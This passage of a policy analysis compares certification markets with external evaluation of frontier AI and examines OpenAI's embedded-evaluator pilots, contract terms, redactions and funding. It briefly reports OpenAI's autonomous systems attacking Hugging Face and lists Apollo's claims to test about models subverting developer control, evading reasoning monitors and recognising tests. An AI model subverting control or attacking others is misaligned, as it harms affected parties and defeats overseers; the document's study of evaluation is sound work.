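Randomising individual assessments would help. An experiment would need about 40 independent assessments in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in false reports from 29% to 5%, the fall seen in Gujarat. Detecting a fall half as large would take about 200 in each group. Repeated assessments of one developer's models aren't fully independent, so the real numbers would be higher. Researchers could add assessments of models that anyone can download, but an evaluator has little reason to please the maker of a model it can test without permission.

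The experiment would also have to vary the choice of evaluator separately from the method of payment. Otherwise, as with the Gujarat package, it would be unclear which change produced the result. Assignments might need to be long. Duflo and colleagues suggest more than a year where an auditor first has to learn a client's books, and an embedded evaluator similarly needs time to learn how a developer works.

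Developers would have to agree in advance to accept whichever evaluator they drew and to give every evaluator the same access. Although the law in Gujarat required an audit, only about 70% of plants submitted one each year, at similar rates in both groups. If AI developers could withdraw after drawing a strict evaluator, the most worrying models might be missing from one group in the comparison.

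## Evidence from credit ratings, vehicle inspections and other certification markets

In most certification markets, nobody assigns certifiers to clients at random, so economists study the effects of changes that clients had little control over, such as a new way of charging fees or the arrival of a competitor. These studies are less conclusive than the Gujarat experiment, but they cover more certifiers over longer periods.

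### When bond issuers began to pay

Until July 1974, the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its bond ratings. It then began to charge the companies that issued the bonds, as its main competitor, Moody's, had done since 1970. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose to match Moody's. A general improvement in companies' finances can't explain this, because it would have raised both agencies' ratings.

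S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut the interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and saved an issuer $51,000 a year, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating, as would be expected if it had a conflict of interest.

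But a higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switches and found that issuer-paid ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to investor-paid ratings. When the issuer-paid agency was more optimistic about a company, that company later earned higher profits. One explanation is that a company shares more private information with an agency it has hired. S&P may have become more generous partly because it knew more, and this information could well matter most for the weaker companies whose ratings rose.

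The switch made ratings more favourable, but whether it also made them less accurate is unclear. Comparisons of AI evaluators would have the same problem. If evaluators paid by developers also get better access, their reports could be both more favourable and better informed. Only later evidence about the models could show which effect was larger.

### Raters that investors pay

*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) cites an observation that agencies stopped relying on investors' fees just as cheap photocopying made ratings easier to share. A few agencies still charge investors, and the best studied is the American firm Egan-Jones.

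Egan-Jones's most useful effect may have been on its competitors. *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating* (Xia, 2014) compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to rate it too. The study covered 588 companies between 1999 and 2011, according to a CFA Institute summary of the same title (2014). After Egan-Jones began rating a company, S&P's ratings of it became three times as responsive to changes in its risk of default, and investors reacted more strongly when S&P downgraded it.

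Egan-Jones chose which companies to rate and when, which weakens the inference. It may have started with companies that were already attracting attention, and S&P might have examined those more carefully even without a competitor. But S&P seems to have responded only where Egan-Jones's rating was lower than its own. Fear of looking too generous would produce that difference, while general attention wouldn't obviously do so. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* reports a similar effect on the companies themselves. Managers volunteered more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their company, especially where the agencies paid by issuers tended to inflate ratings.

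Investors can also want generous ratings. American insurers must hold more capital against bonds with lower ratings, so they gain from bonds that combine a high yield with a good rating. Oxford Law Blogs' *Conflict of Interest in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (2022) describes a study that found Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, gave more favourable ratings to bonds with higher yields. The link was stronger for the kinds of bonds insurers usually buy. An AI evaluator paid by AI developers' customers could face similar pressure if those customers needed a certificate to satisfy a regulator or an insurer.

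Comparisons of accuracy don't clearly favour investor-paid or issuer-paid rating agencies. *Does Regulatory Certification Affect the Information Content of Credit Ratings?* (Bruno, Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2016) found that an investor-paid agency's ratings were timelier than an issuer-paid agency's. But *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared the investor-paid agency Egan-Jones with two issuer-paid agencies, and found that S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Egan-Jones changed its ratings more often, so it made fewer large sudden downgrades but more reversals. Differences between individual agencies seem to matter at least as much as who pays them.

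Charging investors does not guarantee good conduct either. In 2013 the SEC, the American securities regulator, revoked the registration of Egan-Jones, which charged investors, to rate asset-backed and government securities. The case for an evaluator with a different source of income is therefore stronger if it works alongside evaluators that developers pay, because each has to worry about what the other will publish.

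### A third rating agency

Moody's and S&P had long dominated corporate bond ratings when Fitch began to expand in the 1990s. In the median industry, Fitch issued less than a tenth of ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Its share grew much faster in some industries than in others, and Becker and Milbourn used these differences to study how Moody's and S&P responded to competition from 1995 to 2006.

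Where Fitch gained market share, S&P's ratings of companies rose. An increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share went with an upgrade of one step, such as from A− to A, for about one company in five. The estimate falls to one in nine after allowing for changes in companies' finances and for lasting differences between companies. For ratings of individual bonds, it is about one in 17.

Ratings also became less informative. Where Fitch had a small market share, companies that S&P rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade, compared with only 2.2 times where Fitch had a large share. The link between ratings and the interest rates investors demanded weakened too.

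Ratings shopping is an unlikely explanation, because Moody's and S&P rate almost every public corporate bond in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. A company could add a rating from Fitch but couldn't hide the other two. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the future profits a good reputation would bring, so the older agencies had less reason to protect their reputations, as Strausz's model of capture predicts.

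Fitch didn't expand at random, and it might have grown fastest in industries where ratings were about to rise for other reasons. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that its growth followed profits or the demand for debt, and they got similar results when they predicted its later growth from its market share in 1995. However, *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Such differences might also account for the weaker link between ratings and defaults, so the evidence that competition weakened it is only moderate.

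Competition had better results when S&P began rating insurance companies, a market that A.M. Best alone had previously controlled. S&P set a higher standard than A.M. Best for a similar rating, and the insurers that sought a second rating were better than average for their A.M. Best grade. This fits Lizzeri's account of competing certifiers.

*Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* finds that, from 2000 to 2016, S&P and Moody's rated governments higher after Fitch gained market share, but lower after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. DBRS itself seems to have been fairly lenient. The number of certifiers is therefore a poor guide to how strict they will be. It also matters whether a new certifier attracts clients by being more lenient or by offering good clients a way to stand out.

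### Garages with competitors nearby

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions standards. The state fixed the price at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so garages couldn't undercut each other, but they could attract customers by passing cars that should fail. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010.

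The pass rate rose by about 0.07 percentage points for each additional garage within 0.2 miles. Only 7% of cars failed, so roughly one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed was passed instead. The estimate was slightly larger after Bennett and colleagues controlled for each car's make, model, age and mileage, and for the area where the owner had it tested.

Two further comparisons make it less likely that cars in areas with many garages were cleaner in ways the data didn't capture. First, some garages test only the vehicles of one organisation, such as a police department or a university, and have no customers to lose. Their pass rates didn't rise when there were more garages nearby. Second, a rule change made it harder to cheat on cars from model year 2001 onwards. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points for older cars but made almost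 no difference for newer ones. Part of this gap may arise because older cars fail more often, which gives garages more failures to overlook.

A garage that inspects cars can be captured without any explicit bribe, because a satisfied customer may also bring in repair work. The test fee alone, $27 at the higher rate, gives the garage little reason to risk its licence. But Bennett and colleagues cite an estimate that servicing and repairs on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee cost more than $2,200 a year. About half of that is gross profit for the garage, or around 40 times the higher test fee. They also found that owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

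New garages responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones, although new garages without competitors nearby were slightly stricter than average. A garage that opens among established competitors has to win customers quickly, and many fail within two years. New AI evaluators that depend on fees may face similar pressure, particularly if developers already have relationships with established evaluators.

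Each extra competitor adds little cheating compared with the total that other researchers have estimated. Studies of an older tailpipe test in California, Mexico and New York suggested that garages passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. Reducing the number of garages would probably have left much of this cheating in place. Enforcement did not eliminate it either. New York audited garages nearly 7,000 times in 2010 and revoked 66 licences, yet the link between competition and leniency appears in data that include that year.

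### Factory auditors who return

Large companies often hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of almost 6,000 suppliers in 66 countries, all by the same auditing company. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the team included someone who had audited the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

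Returning auditors may report fewer violations because they have become friendly with the managers, but Short and colleagues offer another explanation that doesn't involve dishonesty. People tend to look where they have looked before, so an auditor who found blocked exits last year may check the exits again and overlook unpaid overtime. A new auditor has different habits and may look elsewhere. If this is right, changing the people who do an assessment could help even when the evaluator is honest.

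Unlike the researchers in Gujarat, Short and colleagues had no second measurement of which violations existed. A factory may have fewer violations on a second visit because it fixed the problems the auditor found on the first. A supplier that pays for its own audit may also be more confident of passing. And a longer list of violations doesn't always mean a better audit, since earlier research suggests that new government inspectors are more likely to cite trivial breaches.

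Still, missed violations can be disastrous. In 2012 a fire at a factory in Pakistan killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. A few weeks earlier, auditors had certified that the factory met a respected standard for working conditions.

The findings on familiarity and experience conflict when applied to embedded AI evaluators. Someone who has spent months working inside a developer knows where to look, but is also more likely to have grown used to how it works. An evaluation organization could staff each assessment with both experienced people and people who have never worked with that developer.

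### Restaurant grades and surgeons' death rates

In 1998 Los Angeles County began issuing hygiene grade cards, each showing a letter grade, for restaurants to display in their windows. The economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that inspection scores rose and customers became more responsive to hygiene. They also compared Los Angeles with the rest of California and estimated that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%. The grade cards became a famous example of how a coarse grade can make sellers improve.

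A 2019 re-analysis by Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader overturned the result on illness. They pointed out that a very large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. They also found similar falls in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed how they graded restaurants. The rise in inspection scores is weaker evidence by itself, because inspectors may have become reluctant to leave a restaurant just short of an A.

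Detailed reports can also change behaviour for the worse. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published the death rates of heart surgery patients by hospital and surgeon, adjusted for how ill the patients were. Surgeons could improve their rates by operating better or by turning away patients whose risks the adjustment underestimated. *Is More Information Better?* (2003), by David Dranove and colleagues, compared elderly heart patients in these states with those elsewhere. It found that the reports helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but also led surgeons and hospitals to select healthier patients. Costs rose, and sicker patients did worse. Other changes in the two states might have contributed, and the study covers only the first few years.

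An AI developer could do the equivalent by choosing which models, versions or uses an evaluator examines. A published failure rate could improve because the developer withheld its most worrying model from testing. This would happen whether the evaluator published a letter grade or a detailed report, so its control over what it tests may matter more than the format of its results.

### Why Underwriters Laboratories has lasted

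Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to test their products, yet its mark has kept a good reputation for more than a century. Barnett's *Intermediaries Revisited* reports that UL tested almost 90,000 products in 2009 and that its mark appeared on 20 billion items from more than 66,000 manufacturers. Supporters of private AI certification often cite UL as evidence that developers could safely pay their own assessors.

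The legal scholar Gabriel Weil disputes this in the AI Frontiers essay that argues for compulsory insurance. UL began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, backed by fire insurers. Electricity was new and dangerous, and the insurers would have to pay if a product that passed the tests burned down a building. Their financial stake explains how UL earned its reputation, but not how UL kept it after manufacturers took over its funding.

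Weil's explanation is that someone who buys a faulty heater may lose their own home, so buyers want a mark they can trust and manufacturers want to offer them one. New York's emissions tests fit this explanation, because most of the harm from a dirty car falls on other people and its owner wants a pass. Gujarat's polluting plants fit it too. Bonds fit less well, because agencies inflated ratings before the financial crisis even though investors bear the losses on bad bonds themselves. Some investors may have cared more about satisfying rules that depended on ratings than about the risk itself.

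Barnett emphasises certifiers' legal form. Most leading certifiers of consumer and industrial goods have been nonprofits or have taken other forms that limit how much money owners and managers can take out. Almost all the leading financial certifiers abandoned such forms in the years before the crisis. The timing is suggestive, but much else changed in finance during those years. Nonprofits can also give in to competition. Bennett and colleagues cite a study finding that nonprofit liver transplant centres exaggerated their patients' illness to move them up the waiting list. UL may eventually provide better evidence, since it moved its testing business into a for-profit company in 2012 and sold shares in it to the public in 2024.

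A simpler explanation is that UL has a huge number of clients and its mistakes can cause visible fires. If its 66,000 clients were equally large, the earlier calculation implies that doing one of them a favour would benefit UL only if the chance of exposure were below one in 66,000. Some manufacturers are much larger than others, but even one that provided 1% of UL's income would have little power over UL if investigators could trace a fire to a faulty product.

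However, UL's long survival doesn't prove that its tests are rigorous. Barnett argues that a dominant certifier can let its standards slip somewhat, because its users would find it costly to switch to an unfamiliar competitor. UL's history therefore shows that a certifier paid by manufacturers can stay useful and trusted for a long time, but it is weaker evidence of how many dangerous products UL misses.

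### How close these markets are to frontier AI

Having many clients isn't enough to keep a certifier honest. The New York garages were lenient even though they averaged at least 600 tests a year, so each customer provided only a tiny share of their business. Nobody can trace a dirty car's emissions to a particular test, so a false pass usually comes to light only if the state investigates the garage. UL has many clients, and failures of the products it certifies can be traced back to it, but frontier AI evaluators may have neither protection.

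| Market | Who usually pays | Clients | How a bad report comes to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bond ratings | Issuers | More than a thousand companies | Default, often years later |
| New York emissions tests | Car owners | Millions of car owners | State audits of garages |
| Factory audits | Suppliers or buyers | Nearly 6,000 suppliers in the study by Short and colleagues | Accidents or investigations |
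| UL product tests | Manufacturers | More than 66,000 manufacturers | Fires and injuries |
| Frontier AI evaluation | Developers, donors or governments | About five leading developers | Quickly for some public behaviour, perhaps never for internal use |

The closest comparison to AI evaluation is probably the rating of complex securities built from mortgages and other loans. A rating agency can assess an ordinary company from its public accounts even if the company refuses to cooperate. But Becker and Milbourn note that issuers of these securities could prevent a rating by withholding information, much as an AI developer can withhold an unreleased model. A fairly small group of investment banks arranged many of the deals, so losing one bank's business would have been costly for an agency.

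A study summarised in the Review of Finance found that credit rating agencies erred most towards optimism on whichever type of security earned them the most. In 2005 they earned about 2.5 times as much from complex securities as from corporate bonds. Investors learned within a few years that the ratings had been wrong, when borrowers stopped paying their mortgages. By contrast, if an AI developer's safeguards against a rare disaster were weak, several years could still pass without one, so readers would learn very little in that time about whether the evaluator had done its job.

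## Contracts: what AI evaluators are allowed to publish

Until an accident exposes a mistake, readers of an AI evaluation have only the evaluator's report. In Lizzeri's model, the certifier chooses its disclosure rule and buyers can see it, but in frontier AI the developer sets part of the rule by contract, and readers usually can't see the contract. However, OpenAI and some of the evaluators it works with have now published enough of their terms to compare them.

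### OpenAI's terms in 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) ends with excerpts from its contracts with outside testers. Evaluators may use their work for research or academic publication if the use isn't commercial, if it discloses no confidential information without OpenAI's written permission, and if OpenAI approves the text in writing before publication.

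The definition of confidential information is very broad. It covers the evaluator's work for OpenAI and the outputs of any model that OpenAI hasn't released by the proposed publication date. It treats each version of a model separately, so results from an early version could apparently stay confidential after a later one is released. If OpenAI decided that a model was too dangerous to release, an evaluator couldn't publish its results without permission.

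OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the approval clause it published doesn't limit OpenAI to those two grounds. It cites METR's report on GPT-5, Apollo Research's on o1 and Irregular's on GPT-5 as work published after its review. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment that compared GPT-5.6 Sol with its pre-release versions, so OpenAI presumably lets evaluators disclose something about unreleased versions.

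These examples don't show how many drafts OpenAI rejected or changed. An evaluator whose draft was rejected would have struggled to tell anyone, because the terms of the agreement were confidential too. The lack of public complaints is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI rarely interfered.

Another excerpt, which uses different legal terms and may come from a different contract, is less restrictive. It exempts non-commercial research on publicly available models and ends most confidentiality duties after two years, except for trade secrets. Two years is too long to help a customer choosing a model now, but a late disclosure could still reveal that an evaluator had been too lenient, which would give it some reason to be careful.

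METR followed a different procedure for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought (the text a model writes while it reasons), and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. METR wrote a private report for each developer, the developers approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. As described, this procedure let developers veto the disclosure of their own information but not METR's conclusions. A reader may still have to take METR's word for a conclusion if the developer withholds the evidence behind it.

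METR designed this exercise to be repeated periodically rather than timed to model releases. A developer that keeps taking part therefore can't avoid scrutiny of a worrying model by not releasing it.

### From pledges to pilots

The case for deeper access became much more prominent after OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research argued that testing a model's final version couldn't have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo also worries that a model may recognise a test and behave differently (evaluation awareness).

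Anthropic pledged to embed independent evaluators with employee-level access. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Sam Altman responded on 12 September with the same pledge for OpenAI. This looks a little like unraveling, with one developer offering to be more open and a rival following so as not to look worse. But making a pledge takes almost no effort, while providing access takes up staff time and may expose secrets, so the terms that followed are better evidence of what developers will accept.

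Ten days later, OpenAI gave more detail, promising to let outside groups assess models during training, but it named no partner and set no access terms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*). The same day, it published principles for such work that would give developers time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

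Giving developers time to fix a problem before it is published is easy to justify when publishing it would help attackers. But the final report should still describe both the problem and the repair. If evaluators could report only the problems that remained, a careful evaluator whose findings had led to many repairs would appear to have found nothing.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its agreements with the four embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge.

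### Transluce: editorial control with two exceptions

Transluce has published the fullest account of its terms. For six weeks from early December, its staff will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read raw chains of thought, selected internal tests and many transcripts from earlier training and testing. They can also read documents from OpenAI's safety cases, which are structured arguments that the company is managing a risk adequately. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

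Transluce has editorial control over its report, with two exceptions. First, OpenAI sees the report in advance and can request the redaction of intellectual property and other non-public information. Non-public information could be a very broad category, since an embedded evaluator is there to see things that aren't public. Second, Transluce can't publish any results on internal-only models.

Other terms partly make up for this. Transluce says it will report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. It can also say whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected those conclusions. If the two disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

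That committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings, so at least one group outside OpenAI's management will learn what Transluce found in the internal-only model. This could do a lot of good if the committee is willing to act, but it is part of OpenAI's governance. The public may never know what the committee read or whether it acted.

### Apollo: redactions and staff testimony

Apollo's pilot is larger, with six staff working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI's description, which Mowshowitz quotes, sets out four claims for Apollo to assess:

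- Training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control.
- Strong tests don't bring out such behaviour.
- Models haven't attempted it during internal use.
- Monitoring a model's reasoning would reveal it.

In its pilot with OpenAI, Apollo Research will publish two reports on its methods, conclusions and limitations, including the questions it couldn't assess. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, even if that information is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't request them just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. It calls its right to describe the limits of its own work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the pilot.

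Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it, which the agreement calls attestation, or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo could look for the gap in the system's records or ask OpenAI to confirm the remark. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions, but it apparently couldn't repeat what the engineer had said.

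This rule is defensible because an engineer may be wrong, and a formal statement makes the company answerable for what it says. But it also gives OpenAI a veto over testimony that no document supports. The veto could matter most for judging how the company really works, because informal decisions are the least likely to be documented.

### METR and Goodfire

In its first embedded assessment at OpenAI, METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. METR can sample saved versions of the model and read records of its behaviour and of the alerts it triggered. METR sets its own priorities within that run.

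OpenAI chose the run, but "the largest" is a fairly good criterion because it leaves little room to pick a flattering example. OpenAI and METR have agreed in principle on a second assessment, of the systems that monitor OpenAI's models.

NPR reports that METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's model development caused concern about how close leading companies are to having AI build its own successors. The assessment shows that evaluators can sometimes publish important information about a developer's internal work, since no test of a released model could have measured that speedup.

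Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience, although Goodfire will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. In economic terms, Goodfire is closer to a consultant than a certifier. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it isn't an independent check on them.

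### What evaluators asked for

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, appeared eight weeks before Transluce announced its terms. The signatories want evaluators to have much more than the pilots provide, including full editorial control and the same access as highly privileged employees. They would allow redactions only if they are time-limited and protect critical interests such as security and customers' information. They also want prompt, unfiltered communication with the developer's board, which Transluce has largely obtained.

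| Terms | Who controls the text | What the developer can keep out | What the evaluator can say about its limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 contract excerpts | OpenAI approves it in writing | Confidential information, including the evaluator's own work | Nothing without permission |
| Transluce's pilot | Transluce | Intellectual property, other non-public information, all results on internal-only models | Declined requests, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |
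| Apollo's pilot | Apollo, subject to redactions | Confidential information, and staff remarks that neither OpenAI nor other evidence confirms | Effects of redactions, declined attestations, questions it couldn't assess |
| The Forum's letter | The evaluator | Only what would harm critical interests, for a limited time | Its access and the terms of the evaluation |

The letter cites the AEF-1 standard as an example of how to put such conditions into practice, and lists early uses by METR, SecureBio and Transluce. Transluce will use the standard to document the conditions of its pilot. The pilot may not meet the standard, but this documentation should make any shortfall easier to see.

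Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, signed the letter in a personal capacity, and Transluce then accepted less than it called for. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Apollo had also said its terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Both may have decided partial access was better than none. They also had little bargaining power, because there are few leading developers and OpenAI could have offered the place to another evaluator. A common minimum standard could strengthen evaluators' position, but only if most of them refuse to work below it.

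### The dispute over "employee-level" access

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' access was very narrow and that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, where staff discuss their work.

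Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Von Arx objects that employees help outsiders discover what they are missing. An evaluator can ask for a document only if it suspects that the document exists, and it would often find out from an engineer's casual remark.

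OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and request official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they are important for assessing key safety claims.

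It seems reasonable for OpenAI to start with limited pilots, especially because outsiders with broad access could leak valuable secrets. Some of the critics' demands would also be hard to meet in full, because internal messages contain personal and commercial matters unrelated to safety. But Altman made his promise without these qualifications. The pilots are a useful expansion of outside testing, but they shouldn't count as evidence that he has kept his promise.

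By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed even about the limited terms. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. OpenAI's published description leaves room for disagreement because it divides the assessment into two stages and, for the first, promises access to "selected" models and "relevant" training data. With terms this vague, a developer can narrow an evaluation after announcing it. Nightingale's researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding.

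### The dismissed researchers

Evaluators that rely on a developer's employees for information also depend on what those employees think they are allowed to say. The Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety team and accused them of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation (relayed in Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). The three had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face attack, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026).

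OpenAI said an internal investigation had found that three safety researchers it fired had broken its rules for handling sensitive information. The researchers replied that working with outside safety groups was part of their jobs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). They also accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

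Outsiders can't judge this case without knowing what the researchers shared and what their managers had authorised. A company is entitled to enforce its rules on secrets, and embedded evaluation would be impossible if staff ignored them. But whoever was right, employees who are unsure what they may share will probably tell evaluators less. The Forum's letter asks developers not to retaliate against evaluators, but it doesn't cover the employees who talk to them. A written list of subjects that staff can discuss without permission would help both sides.

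### Does the right to report a redaction restore unraveling?

The pilots' biggest improvement over the 2025 excerpts is that evaluators can tell readers that something is missing. In theory this could matter a great deal, because unraveling requires readers to notice when a seller withholds information.

Suppose an evaluator makes 30 findings about a developer. Ten are very reassuring, ten are mediocre and ten are bad, and each is worth 100, 40 or 10 to the developer, respectively. The developer can delete any of them. If the evaluator can't mention deletions, readers can't tell a deleted finding from a question that nobody studied. If enough questions went unstudied for ordinary reasons, the developer gains by deleting its mediocre findings as well as its bad ones, just as a developer with a mediocre test result gains by withholding it when enough others never ran the test.

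Now suppose the evaluator has the right to mark each deletion. The developer won't delete a finding worth 100, so readers value a marked deletion at no more than 25, the average value of mediocre and bad findings. The developer then does better by publishing its mediocre findings too. It deletes only bad findings, and readers know this, so unraveling is completely restored.

But developers have some good reasons to delete findings. Suppose six of the 30 findings, two of each kind, would reveal a real trade secret or help an attacker. The developer deletes these whatever they show, and also deletes the other eight bad ones. A marked deletion is then worth about 27. Deletion spares the developer some of the damage of a bad finding, but the developer still publishes the mediocre findings that contain no secrets. If 18 of the findings contain real secrets, a deletion is worth about 42, so the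 developer deletes all its mediocre findings too. In this example, unraveling fails once more than half of the findings contain something the developer has a good reason to withhold.

Embedded evaluations could easily be in that position, because much of their evidence comes from unreleased models and internal records. Evaluators can reduce the problem by separating their conclusions from the sensitive details behind them. For example, a developer may have a good reason to keep the workings of its monitoring system secret, but it rarely has a good reason to hide that the system missed a third of the test attacks.

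The evaluator also has to be specific about what is missing. If a report has 20 findings and each has a one-in-five chance of containing a real secret, about 99% of reports will need at least one redaction even if the developer is completely honest. Readers would therefore learn almost nothing from a general notice that OpenAI redacted some evidence, but much more from a statement that it redacted the main evidence for a particular conclusion. Apollo's terms seem to allow such a statement.

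Apollo's rule against redacting findings just because they are unfavourable helps only if somebody enforces it. If the rule works, the developer deletes only findings that contain real secrets, so readers can assume that a deleted finding is about average, or 50 in the example. But if readers believe the rule works when it doesn't, the developer can delete everything worth less than 50 without arousing suspicion. Somebody who has seen the deleted text therefore needs to check the reasons for deleting it. Under Transluce's terms, the Safety and Security Committee could do this and say publicly whether each redaction was justified without revealing the deleted text.

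The ban on publishing results about internal-only models applies to good and bad results alike, so readers can infer nothing from Transluce's silence about those models. If OpenAI waived the ban for a reassuring result, though, readers would have reason to be suspicious of the results it kept private.

Refusals of access are harder to interpret than redactions. A developer that deletes a finding has read it, but one that refuses access to its internal messages may not know what an evaluator would find there. An evaluator that asks for everything will also be refused many times for innocent reasons. A refusal is more suspicious when the request is narrow and covers something the developer has probably examined itself, such as a list of the most serious alerts from its monitoring system.

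Finally, the evaluator has to be willing to use its right to publish. Transluce hopes to carry out a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, which gives it a reason to be tactful now. But it has publicly committed to reporting which requests OpenAI declined, so readers would notice if its report left them out. Apollo complained publicly less than three weeks after announcing its pilot, when most of the four months remained. This is some evidence against the prediction that evaluators will stay quiet to protect their access. Apollo may have judged that its reputation with readers mattered more than OpenAI's goodwill.

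### What the contracts can't show

A contract shows what an evaluator may publish, but not what it decided to leave out before the developer saw a draft. An evaluator that expects an objection might word a finding vaguely, omit it, or never run the test that would have produced it. The unredacted report would then have the same problem as the public one, so the Safety and Security Committee couldn't discover it by comparing the two. Transluce's list of declined requests also won't include requests that its staff never made because they thought they were hopeless.

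Evaluators could make these omissions easier to notice by publishing their questions and planned tests before they start. Apollo's pilot already does this to some extent, because the four claims it will assess are public. Its final reports should show whether the evidence supports each claim, contradicts it or is too weak to settle it, and readers can see if a claim is missing.

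## Funding records: who pays AI evaluators

An evaluator that needs something from a developer has more reason to leave out an awkward finding. The most obvious need is money, so some evaluators have refused developers' money. But they still depend on developers in other ways, and their donors have interests too.

### Where the money comes from

METR is funded mainly by donations. Its supporters include The Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on the risk of losing control of AI. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations from frontier companies' employees. But developers give it a significant number of free tokens, the units in which they sell the use of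 their models. METR uses these for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations, so they partly subsidize its general work.

Transluce is also a nonprofit, but it does take donations from developers' employees. According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Anthropic employees provided 32% of its revenue in 2025 and OpenAI employees 6%, all as unrestricted donations from their personal holdings. No developer paid it directly. Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations by November 2026, although its policy allows them if both sides disclose the payment. Transluce is not accepting payment for its pilot at OpenAI, but OpenAI will cover the cost of compute and provide devices and a workspace.

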